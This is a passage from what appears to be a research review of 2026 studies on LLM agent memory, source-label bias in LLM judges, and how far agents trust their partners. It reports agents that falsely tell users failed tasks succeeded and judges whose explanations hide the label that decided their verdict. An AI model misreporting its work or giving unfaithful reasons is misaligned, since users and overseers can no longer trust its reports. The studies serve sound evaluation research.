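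Gemini scored 85% with no memory and between 55% and 71% with five ways of supplying it. Since the conversations were designed to mislead, these figures don't measure how often memory does harm in ordinary use. Comparing conversations with and without abuse from the user is more informative. In the abusive version, a user explains that adrenaline would be dangerous for a child with a rare heart condition and is abusive about the model's advice. The model later has to treat a different, healthy child with a severe allergic reaction. Removing the abuse from such conversations while keeping the medical facts raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 91%. The abuse contained no information about the second child, so it should have made no difference. Warning the model about such traps in a prompt raised one memory system's score by about 15 points, almost to the level without memory.

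A correct memory can also become outdated after an agent stores it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar, a task list and a mail program, then changed one detail without announcing it. For example, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar's description, which the agents could see, listed the new name, but agents that had used the calendar before often wrote "attendees" anyway. The calendar ignored the unknown field and saved the event without participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

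When the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 or 4 is the highest, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Up-to-date experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience cut it to 23%. Given this 37-point gain and 40-point loss, experience raises the overall success rate as long as fewer than about 48% of the tools have changed. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks and those with outdated experience in 26% to 49%. In that case, experience helps overall only if fewer than about a quarter of the tools have changed, and possibly far fewer.

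The agents failed because they stopped checking. Without experience, they searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation named the fields, but with experience they searched in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. One agent noticed that the tool's description no longer listed a field and reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done, substituting the success of an earlier call for a check of the current one.

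More experience made this worse. In a version of the test where the final task depended on information from the earlier ones, the agent with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Announcing that the service had changed barely helped. Telling the agent to read back what it had saved and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but required more than twice as many model calls.

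### Faulty rules that produce more faulty rules

Many agents store lessons as well as records. After a task, the model reviews what happened and writes a general rule or skill for later use. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) argues that a faulty rule can survive deletion through a cycle called error reproduction.

Suppose a shopping agent concludes from one success that the cheapest item is always the right one. It then buys the cheapest item every time, and some of those purchases happen to be correct. When it later reviews its successes for new lessons, it finds only purchases of the cheapest item, so it writes the same rule again. Deleting the original rule wouldn't prevent this, because the purchases would still be in memory. The purchases don't confirm the rule either, because the agent never tried anything else.

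Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for such a cycle by flagging rules whose presence went with a success rate at least 5 points lower. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from attempts made with a flagged rule in view. The largest gap was 55 points. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't establish that the errors were passed on. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both a rule and the rules derived from it look harmful.

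A small controlled test supports only part of the theory. An agent solved 23% of 30 tasks without stored skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. That is about five more tasks with the useful skills and one fewer with the wrong ones. If faulty rules do serious damage, the damage must build up over many rounds or depend on the type of task.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of what the agent did and how it turned out, but never stores the rules it infers from them. For each new task, the agent can use similar records directly, copy patterns from successes, draw up a plan from them or write warnings based on failures. It chooses among these methods by averaging how well each worked on similar past tasks, giving more weight to closer and more recent ones. It also subtracts a small penalty for extra model calls and adds a bonus for methods it has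 rarely tried.

In one worked example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Its records include three failures, in which it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. The agent turns these into three warnings, follows them and then discards them. This prevents later tasks from reusing a mistaken warning directly, but the record of the egg task stays in memory, so the warning could still influence them through the actions it led to.

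The most useful comparison is between discarding the rules and keeping them for later tasks. The success rates after ten rounds of learning were as follows, with the same models' results without any memory added for reference:

| Model and tasks | No memory | Rules kept | Rules discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
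| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the rules was better every time. Llama-4-Scout didn't improve over ten rounds of experience when it kept them, but Qwen3-Coder-Next improved a great deal either way. Faulty rules may explain the difference, but a correct rule written for one task may also be too general for the next, or may take up room that a more relevant record could have used.

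Over nine combinations of model and task, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for storing records alone, 49.0% for storing rules alone and 49.3% for storing both. The average without memory was about 41%, so every kind of memory helped on average. But memory sometimes lowered scores sharply. ExpeL, an earlier system that stores lessons, reduced Llama-4-Scout's score on household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%. *HyperSkill* (2026) found smaller losses of 9 and 7 points with two other systems, while its own regularly pruned store of skills did better than no memory.

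An alternative to discarding lessons is to check them before storing them. Having GPT-5.5 vet each new rule raised the shopping agent's success with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A rule that sounds right to a judge may still be a bad guide to the next task. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) instead verifies each lesson by trying it on a set of test cases. This exposed harmful lessons, some of which became safe when their scope was narrowed.

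### How often memory matters

Most of these experiments look for situations in which memory does harm. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined how agents used the memories they received and found that a memory helped in 383 runs and did harm in 16, but the agents solved about as many tasks as they did without memory. Depending on the system, agents with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that they had failed without it and failed 15 to 21 that they had solved, while two runs without memory differed by about 18 tasks in each direction. One reason the total changed so little is that 68% of the beneficial uses were on tasks that the agent already solved every time without memory.

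Whether memory helps may also depend on the agent's ability. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave five models short summaries of similar past repairs before asking them to fix 99 software bugs. The three weaker models gained 1 to 4 points. The two strongest lost 2 to 9 points with every form of memory tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 47.5% to 39.4%. The strongest models still lost points when given the past repair that the benchmark marked as related, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. A strong model may do better by examining the bug than by following a summary of another one. These results are more direct evidence than MedEinst's that resemblance can hurt strong models more, but they come from one run per model, and a model that solves more bugs unaided has more to lose. A developer can find out which group a model belongs to by first running it on a few tasks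 without memory.

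## Judges that can see who made the work

Seeing who made a work can lead a judge to rely on earlier cases, even when it has no memory of them. The judge learned something in training about papers from Harvard and about answers from weak, outdated models, so "Harvard University" on a paper or "GPT-2" above an answer can supply a base rate without anyone stating a number.

The label effect is the change in a verdict when only the stated author or source changes. Researchers measure it by giving a judge the same text several times under different labels. This works well with language models because they don't remember the earlier readings, whereas a human reviewer would notice the repetition. Any consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the label.

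### Identical papers under different names

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and invented 40 authors for them. They placed each author in turn at Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, assessed every combination 50 times with each of five prompts, some written for an editor and some for a specialist reviewer. Including a few anonymous versions for comparison, the model produced 402,500 responses.

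Showing the author's identity made the reviewer 1.7 percentage points less likely to recommend rejection, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%, but raised quality scores by only about 1%. The 1.7-point estimate is less certain than one would expect from 80,500 responses to each prompt, because only 500 of them were anonymous. The difference amounts to roughly eight extra rejections among those 500.

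Papers from the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores, by 1.0% from the editor and 0.6% from the reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in every field (0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences) and remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The reviewer also rejected these papers 0.5 points more often, but that result was barely significant (p = 0.045) even before correction. Coming from a low-prestige university increased rejections by 1.6 points more for women than for men, and this difference remained significant after correction.

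All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so a label had little room to change the decision. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker papers. They had no human reviewers for comparison. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and models judge whether arguments are fallacious, and found that source cues biased people more than models.

Other audits also find that an author's institution affects ratings. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) gave nine older models 252 submissions to a machine-learning conference and changed one fact about the author at a time. All nine favoured highly ranked universities. In roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, the models rated a submission higher when its author was listed with 100 publications at top venues than with none, and they rarely did the reverse. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language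 models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) attached invented CVs, strong or weak, to abstracts and also found that scores depended on the author. Famous names have a less consistent effect. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), an MIT affiliation raised the ratings that all four models gave to economics papers, but the names of leading male economists raised ratings from GPT, Gemma and Llama and not from Claude.

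Macharla Vasu and colleagues also looked for preferences that the final ratings don't reveal. The small model Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number rating 94% of the time whichever university was named. The researchers also averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This average was higher for the stronger university in 69% of comparisons and for the weaker one in 27%. They suggest that training may have masked the model's preference without removing it. But they rounded the averages to two decimal places, so a difference of a hundredth of a point was enough to count. The 69% therefore measures how consistent the preference is, not how large, and whole-number ratings would hide a small preference however the model was trained.

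Small preferences still matter for borderline papers. The model QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when the author was from a highly ranked university and 17.5% when the author was from a lower-ranked one. It rejected 3.2% of previously accepted papers with the highly ranked university and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one. Most of the new acceptances would have happened with either university, but the choice of university affected about one in 25 of the previously rejected papers.

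### Filenames, and work labelled as the judge's own

Newer judges also respond to labels, even when the label is only a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four of his own unpublished texts, including an exam answer and part of a book. He gave them filenames such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude", and had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing from 0 to 10. Each judge scored each text 152 times under each name.

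The average effects were small. Compared with a human or neutral filename, an AI's name lowered Sol's scores by 0.09 and Argon's by 0.20, and raised Sonnet's by 0.12. Effects on individual texts could be much larger and go in opposite directions. When the filename named Claude instead of a rival, Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 higher but the book extract 0.56 lower. Changing the filename could move Sonnet's average score for the extract by as much as 0.85, though its best and worst texts were only 1.9 points apart.

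Popov then repeated the test on 90 AI-written texts and separated the part of the label effect that was consistent across texts from the part that varied with the text. The consistent part made up about 63% of the label-related variance for Sol and Argon, but only 18% for Sonnet. An audit that reported only averages would miss most of the effect in Sonnet.

The effect can also depend on how the judge receives the file. In his main experiment, Popov put the filename into the prompt as text, and Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.69 higher with "Claude" in the name than with a neutral name. When he uploaded the file in a different system, the same change lowered the score by 0.28. The upload test was a small side experiment with one model and one text, but it suggests that developers should test for label effects in the system they will use.

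A judge that sees a real model name learns whose work it is and can also be swayed by that model's reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these effects by telling ten judges only that the work was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". To remove clues from writing style, they had the judges score sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a list of 200. Each judge saw pairs of its own and others' selections that it had rated about equally without labels.

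Judges scored work 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Compared with unlabelled work, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Neither task has a right answer, and Chae and colleagues leave open whether the labels have the same effect when a judge can verify the work.

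### Labels that the explanation leaves out

A label effect is harder to notice if the judge explains its verdict without mentioning the label. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two stories, and to give a reason. They then swapped the labels and asked again. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as a human expert's and the second as an unknown source's, but 44% of the time after the swap. Across the comparisons, work attributed to experts did best, followed by work attributed to people in general, language models and unknown sources. The models never mentioned a label in their explanations, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

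A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, all now old, with more kinds of label. The table gives the results for stories. A shift is the change in the first story's win rate, in percentage points, when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Shift, human or AI author | Explanations mentioning it | Shift, educated or uneducated author | Explanations mentioning it |
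|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Qwen3-235B's shift of 74 points means the education label decided the winner in at least 74 of the 100 pairs. Since only 13% of its explanations mentioned the label, at least 61% left it out when it had decided the verdict.

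The models mentioned some labels more often in their explanations when they judged factual answers. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of these explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 58%. The other four models mentioned it in 7% or less.

Explanations can also mention a label that had little effect on the judge's choice. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed their choices. Swapping labels is a better test of these judges than reading their explanations, which would lead an auditor to worry about ethnicity and almost completely miss the preference for human authors.

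Some reviews openly cite a label as a reason for the verdict. One that Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected reads, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." That may be poor reviewing, but the reader can discount it. It is a case of substitution when the verdict rests on the label but the explanation praises the work's clarity.

### What happens inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for label effects in a model's internal activity. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 benchmark questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of misleading cue. The prestige cue was the label "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an otherwise identical answer. For the authority cue, the researchers had a model insert citations, which slightly changed the text.

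Bad labels lowered the judges' scores more than good labels raised them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, the label "GPT-2:" lowered the score by 0.38 on average, while "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. The unfavourable authority cue lowered it by 0.79, and the favourable one had almost no effect. All seven judges showed this asymmetry when the researchers pooled the cues, and it persisted when the prompt included instructions to mark strictly or to reason before scoring.

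At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues compared the activations at the end of the prompt with and without a cue. Prompts without cues produced similar activations, while most cues moved the activations away from that cluster. Each kind of cue moved them in its own small set of directions, and these sets became easier to tell apart in the later layers. The activations could reveal a cue even when the score stayed the same, so a change in activations doesn't by itself show that the cue biased the judge.

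To test whether these directions affect scores, Xu and colleagues changed the activations directly. Adding a cue's direction to the activations for a clean answer lowered its score, much as the cue itself does, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back up. Random changes of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The tests covered three unfavourable cues, including a note that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answer. It's unclear whether prestige was one of them, so we can't be sure that "GPT-2:" lowers scores in the same way.

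The activations also help predict when a cue will lower an answer's score. Xu and colleagues tested a simple formula based on the activations on three benchmarks they hadn't used for training. Given two answers, only one of which would lose at least a point, the formula picked that one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read the text. A developer with access to a judge's activations could use such a formula to decide which verdicts to check again.

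### Lower standards or weaker judgement

Most of these experiments can't show whether a favourable label only lowers the standard for acceptance or also makes the judge worse at telling good work from bad. Howell and colleagues used only good papers, and Chae and colleagues matched the selections for quality.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, such as an abstract that reported a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results showed 2.25. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed the papers with no author information, with prestigious affiliations, and with invented affiliations that sounded like small institutions. The affiliations had no reliable effect on how many errors the models found. On the versions without planted errors, each model's average scores differed by no more than 0.06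 points across the three conditions.

This is evidence against a loss of ability, but the models had little ability to begin with. With an ordinary prompt, they found only 12% of the errors. When they saw only the text, they gave every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, an average score between 7.0 and 7.2. A model that hardly checks an unknown author's paper can't check a famous author's paper much less carefully. The same experiment would be far more informative with a judge that finds most of the errors.

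*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate the two effects, but its judges see a record of the steps behind a recommendation instead of an author's name. It reports that more detailed records shift the judges' threshold, making them more likely to reject correct work.

Popov's results suggest that labels can change how a model ranks texts, as well as raise or lower all their scores equally. If a label added the same amount to every text's score, texts with that label would stay in the same order. The labels' effects on Sonnet's scores varied so much between texts that giving all of them the same new label could change their order. Popov had no independent measure of the texts' quality, so he can't say which order was better. But if an irrelevant filename changes the order, at least one of the two orders must be partly wrong.

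Even a constant shift does damage when the judge compares works with different labels. In the invented experiment described earlier, the average scores of sound and flawed work were 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a good record lowered the threshold by 1.1. That is equivalent to adding 0.55 to the score of work with a good record and subtracting 0.55 from the rest. If the records have nothing to do with quality, this adds variation that doesn't help, and the distance across all the work falls to

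1.4 / √(1 + 0.55²) ≈ 1.2

If the better source really does produce better work, however, using the label can make the judge more accurate.

### When a label is good evidence

Howell and colleagues accept that an affiliation can be informative in ordinary life. They argue that it carried no information in their experiment, because the papers were identical, and that the remaining effect is therefore bias. But the model couldn't know the affiliation was uninformative, just as it couldn't know this about the records in the invented experiment, so using the university to settle a doubt about a paper isn't necessarily an error.

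How much weight the label deserves depends on how well the judge can assess the work. If scores follow the bell curves described earlier and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the right shift in the threshold, in standard deviations, is

shift = ln(odds ratio) / distance

The odds ratio is the odds that one source's work is sound divided by the same odds for the other source. If 90% of one source's work is sound and 66% of the other's, the ratio is about 4.6. With a distance of 1.4, the correct shift is 1.1, which the invented judge used. If the sources are equally reliable, the correct shift is zero. If a judge separates sound from flawed work twice as well, the correct shift is half as large.

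This defence requires the model's beliefs about the sources to be roughly right. Howell and colleagues tested some of those beliefs by having another old model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. It gave tenure to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, compared with national figures of 41% and 54%. It also gave tenure much more often to people at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. Tenure doesn't measure a paper's quality, and the CVs came from a different model from the judge. Still, the CVs show that a model can be wrong even about which of two groups has the higher rate.

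The label also has to be true to be useful. Anyone can put "expert" or a model's name in a filename, and the more people do so falsely, the less a judge can rely on the label.

How useful the label is also depends on the task. An expert's answer to a factual question is more likely to be correct in ways that a judge can't check, and an answer from 1950 may be out of date. Using the author's identity to judge a short story is harder to justify, since the judge can read the whole story. Yet swapping human and AI labels in *The Silent Judge* shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points on stories and only 4 on factual answers.

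A judge may also use a label as a stand-in for some other fact, and supplying that fact can make the label unnecessary. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Three large models favoured people from the Global South, but the preference was weak or absent when the two countries had similar incomes. The models seem to have used region mainly as a sign of need. If a judge uses a university's name as a sign of good equipment or careful methods, a description of the equipment and methods should be more informative.

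Even if a famous name accurately predicts quality, an editor who sees both the name and a score that already reflects it counts the name twice. Acceptances that depended on the name also become part of the author's record, so the base rate the next judge uses partly reflects the name's influence on earlier decisions.

### Hiding the author, and other remedies

Removing the label is the most direct remedy. Howell and colleagues prefer it to giving the model instructions, because a developer controls exactly what text a model receives. Human reviewing offers some precedent. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, hiding authors' names lowered acceptance rates for authors at top institutions.

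But deleting the name may not hide the author. Before Howell and colleagues altered the papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but that data included earlier versions and press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to change titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers. Alharbi also removed acknowledgements and reference lists, because funders and self-citations can reveal an author. This makes the review more anonymous but removes material a reviewer may need.

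Writing style can also identify a source. When Popov gave AI-written texts neutral filenames, Sol and Argon scored texts by their own company's models 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than predicted from each judge's general strictness and each writer's general quality. Sonnet scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than predicted. These differences are larger than the average label effects in the same study. They could reflect recognition of the source or shared taste. Chae and colleagues had judges assess unlabelled selections without seeing any prose by other models. After adjusting for quality and strictness and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between selections, they found no clear preference among the judges for their own selections.

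A developer who hides names should hide all of them, because a missing name can work like a bad label when other submissions have names. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, even authors at the less prestigious universities did better with the reviewer than anonymous authors did, and "unknown source" came last in *The Silent Judge*.

Popov suggests scrambling metadata, which could be as simple as giving every file a random or neutral name, but he hasn't tested this. He also suggests averaging over several judges and repeated runs. Repeated runs of one judge remove only random variation. Averaging over different judges helps when their biases point in opposite directions. On Popov's own texts, the effects of an AI's name on the three judges' scores (−0.09, +0.12 and −0.20) average out to −0.06. But on the AI-written texts, all three judges scored texts with AI labels between 0.11 and 0.13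 lower than those with human labels, so averaging would not reduce the bias.

Telling the judge to ignore the label is less reliable. Howell and colleagues cite studies in which instructions to be fair produced superficial or unstable improvements. Strict marking instructions didn't remove the penalties that Xu and colleagues found. Instructions to disregard an earlier score also work inconsistently.

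Telling a model to *check* something can help more. When Alharbi's prompt told the models to compare the abstract with the results and the figures with the text, they found 22% of the planted errors instead of 12%. They still missed most of them, but each error found is evidence about the paper itself, so the judgment depends less on the author's name.

If the author's record is useful, a program can factor it in after the judge has scored the anonymous work, just as it can with an earlier score. The program should use the author's measured failure rate instead of whatever the model associates with the name.

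## Agents that check a reliable partner or familiar user less

A judge that sees a famous name on a paper is given an existing reputation, while an agent that works with the same partner many times can build up a track record for that partner itself. That record may then affect whether the agent checks the partner's work at all. If the agent has to give something up for each check, researchers can count its checks to measure how far it relies on the record.

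### A game in which checks cost money

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a survival game. Four agents are locked in a room and need a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent can read only its own puzzle. For the other three, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password built from the endorsed answers. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and dead agents score nothing.

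Agents A, B and C run on the model under test. D always holds the fourth puzzle and follows a script, so Chen can decide when D is wrong. The others can only infer that D made a mistake, either because one of them paid to solve the fourth puzzle and got a different answer or because a volunteer died. After an escape, they know that all four answers were right.

The agents carry a running summary from one game to the next, and the no-history baseline is the same model without that summary. Chen needed this comparison because some models check strangers far more than others do. D is always right in one condition. In the others, D fails on a fixed schedule over 11 games: in game 1 only, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5.

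### Checks on a partner who is always right

The table gives the average number of checks per game by the three tested agents together, leaving out games in which D was wrong:

| Model | No history | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
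| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checks by more than half, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The paper is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant.

Most of the saving came from fewer checks on D's teammates. Chen also reports the share of checks that went to D's puzzle, the fourth, and multiplying that share by the total number of checks gives a rough count of checks on D. For GPT-5.1, this count fell from 0.20 per game to 0.06, so about 2.2 of the 2.4 checks it saved were on copies of itself. For Opus, the count fell from about 1.2 to 0.2, which accounts for 1.0 of the 3.5 checks it saved. Models usually started with the first two puzzles and reached D's only in later rounds, so a team that escaped quickly never got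 to D. The models seem to have learned that the whole team was reliable.

The agents were also open about their reasons, so this wasn't substitution. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

### After the partner fails

The effect of a single failure in game 1 varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as with no history. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did when D was always right, but still less than half as often as with no history. Sonnet's rate of checking didn't change.

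The models also differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% with no history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Chen describes Opus and Sonnet as rechecking the whole team, because the share they aimed at D stayed at its no-history level of about 24%. That description doesn't fit Sonnet, which made no extra checks in this condition. It only partly fits Opus, which aimed just 12% of its checks at D when D was always right. Nearly half of the checks Opus added after the failure went to D.

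When D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, checks rose to 2.5 per game for Opus and 2.9 for Sonnet. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the two failures came at the very start, as if D's good start had made Opus more lenient. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead aimed a larger share of their late checks at D when it failed after a good start than when it failed from the outset. The shares were 92% and 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

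The agents aimed more of their checks at D after two failures in a row than after two failures four games apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when the failures came in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when they came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. An agent that only counted failures would check D equally in both cases, and one that gave recent failures more weight would check D more when the failures were spread out. Chen suggests that the agents remember the past as a short story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable".

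Averaging accounts for a third of Sonnet's gap and more than half of Opus's. When failures were scattered, three of the nine games in the average came before the second failure. If that failure had raised suspicion as much as two in a row did, the average shares would have been about 46% for Sonnet and 43% for Opus. The evidence wasn't quite equal either, since the agents had to work out who was at fault, and two conflicts in a row over the same puzzle point to D more clearly than scattered ones.

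### Was it sensible to stop checking?

After five games without a failure, the 95% upper bound on D's failure rate is still 45%, and after ten it is 26%. But checks are expensive in this game.

Suppose an agent is sure of the other three answers and thinks D is wrong with probability p. If it volunteers at once, it can expect 4(1 − p) coins. If it checks D first, it will have three coins left and lose a round. If nobody else volunteers in that round, it has a one in four chance of dying, so it can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 coins. Checking is then better only if p is above about 44%.

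After five good games, even the upper bound on the risk falls to about that level. An agent that initially thought all failure rates equally likely would then estimate the risk at 1 in 7, far below that level. If the delay were harmless, the threshold would be 25%, and the same agent's estimate would fall below it after three good games. The four models were therefore right to stop checking so soon.

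The same track record would be a poor reason to stop checking if the stakes were higher. Chen kept the payoffs fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the models weighed the stakes or would have checked less after a few successes whatever the stakes.

### What killed the agents

Chen reports how many agents survived and what killed the rest, pooled over all the schedules with failures. Multiplying the death rate by the share of deaths from each cause gives the chance per game that an agent died that way:

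| Model | Checks per game | Killed by a wrong password | Killed because nobody volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 4.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 5.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 4.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 0.6% | 55.6% |

Flash's caution protected its agents from wrong answers, which killed about nine times as many GPT-5.1 agents as Flash agents. But more than half of Flash's agents died because no agent would commit to a password. GPT-5.1 scored highest on every schedule and Flash scored lowest.

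Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That holds for work in which delay is as dangerous as in this game, where every round without a volunteer kills someone. A death also costs an agent at most four coins. Flash's agents each spent about 1.25 more coins per game than GPT-5.1's and were 4.4 percentage points less likely to die from a wrong password. If delay did no harm, that extra caution would be worthwhile once a death cost more than about 28 coins. A reviewer who waits for a test run usually loses only a few minutes, and the harm from a bad patch can easily outweigh the time spent on 28 test runs.

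Flash may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to trust, since it is a smaller and older model. The samples are small, with five runs per model when D was always right and ten for each failure schedule. The puzzles used one- and two-digit arithmetic, which gave agents little reason to doubt each other, and agents might be slower to stop checking code or research. The pooled deaths don't show how often agents accepted a wrong answer *because* D had a good record, which a reversed-history test would measure.

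### Agents that know whom to distrust

In Chen's game, a record mainly helps an agent decide whether to pay for a check. Records can also help an agent predict what others will do, but the agent still has to use the prediction. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of 20 deals, such as the terms of a drone-delivery project. Each deal settled five issues and needed four of the five votes. Every agent had a private table of what each option was worth to it and what it would get without a deal. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. In every game, at least one possible deal would have satisfied all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur.

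After each game, the agents gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, and only those scores carried over to the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores: an agent could report good and bad behaviour for a formula to combine, follow a fixed rubric, or use its own criteria. They focused on Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method.

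That knowledge alone didn't reliably help. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal when one of the honest agents was a hard bargainer, with ranges covering the three scoring methods.

| What the agents received | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Scores only | 35.5–45.0% | 43.0–48.5% |
| Scores and advice on using them | 58.0–68.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
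| The same advice, every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| The same advice, random scores | 55.5% | 33.5% |

None of the gains from scores alone was statistically significant. Advice on how to use the scores raised Grok's rate by up to 23 points and Gemini's by up to 16. The last two rows show that the advice had its full effect only when the scores were informative. Sarker and colleagues also took scores that Grok agents had formed without the advice and gave them to Grok agents that had it. Agreement rose by 17 to 31 points compared with scores alone, so the earlier agents had useful information that they hadn't used. With two hard bargainers instead of one, Grok gained at most 12 points and Gemini had no significant gain.

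Many negotiations failed by a single vote. In about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against a proposal that would have satisfied every honest agent. These bargainers usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never realised that the saboteur's certain "no" made their own vote decisive.

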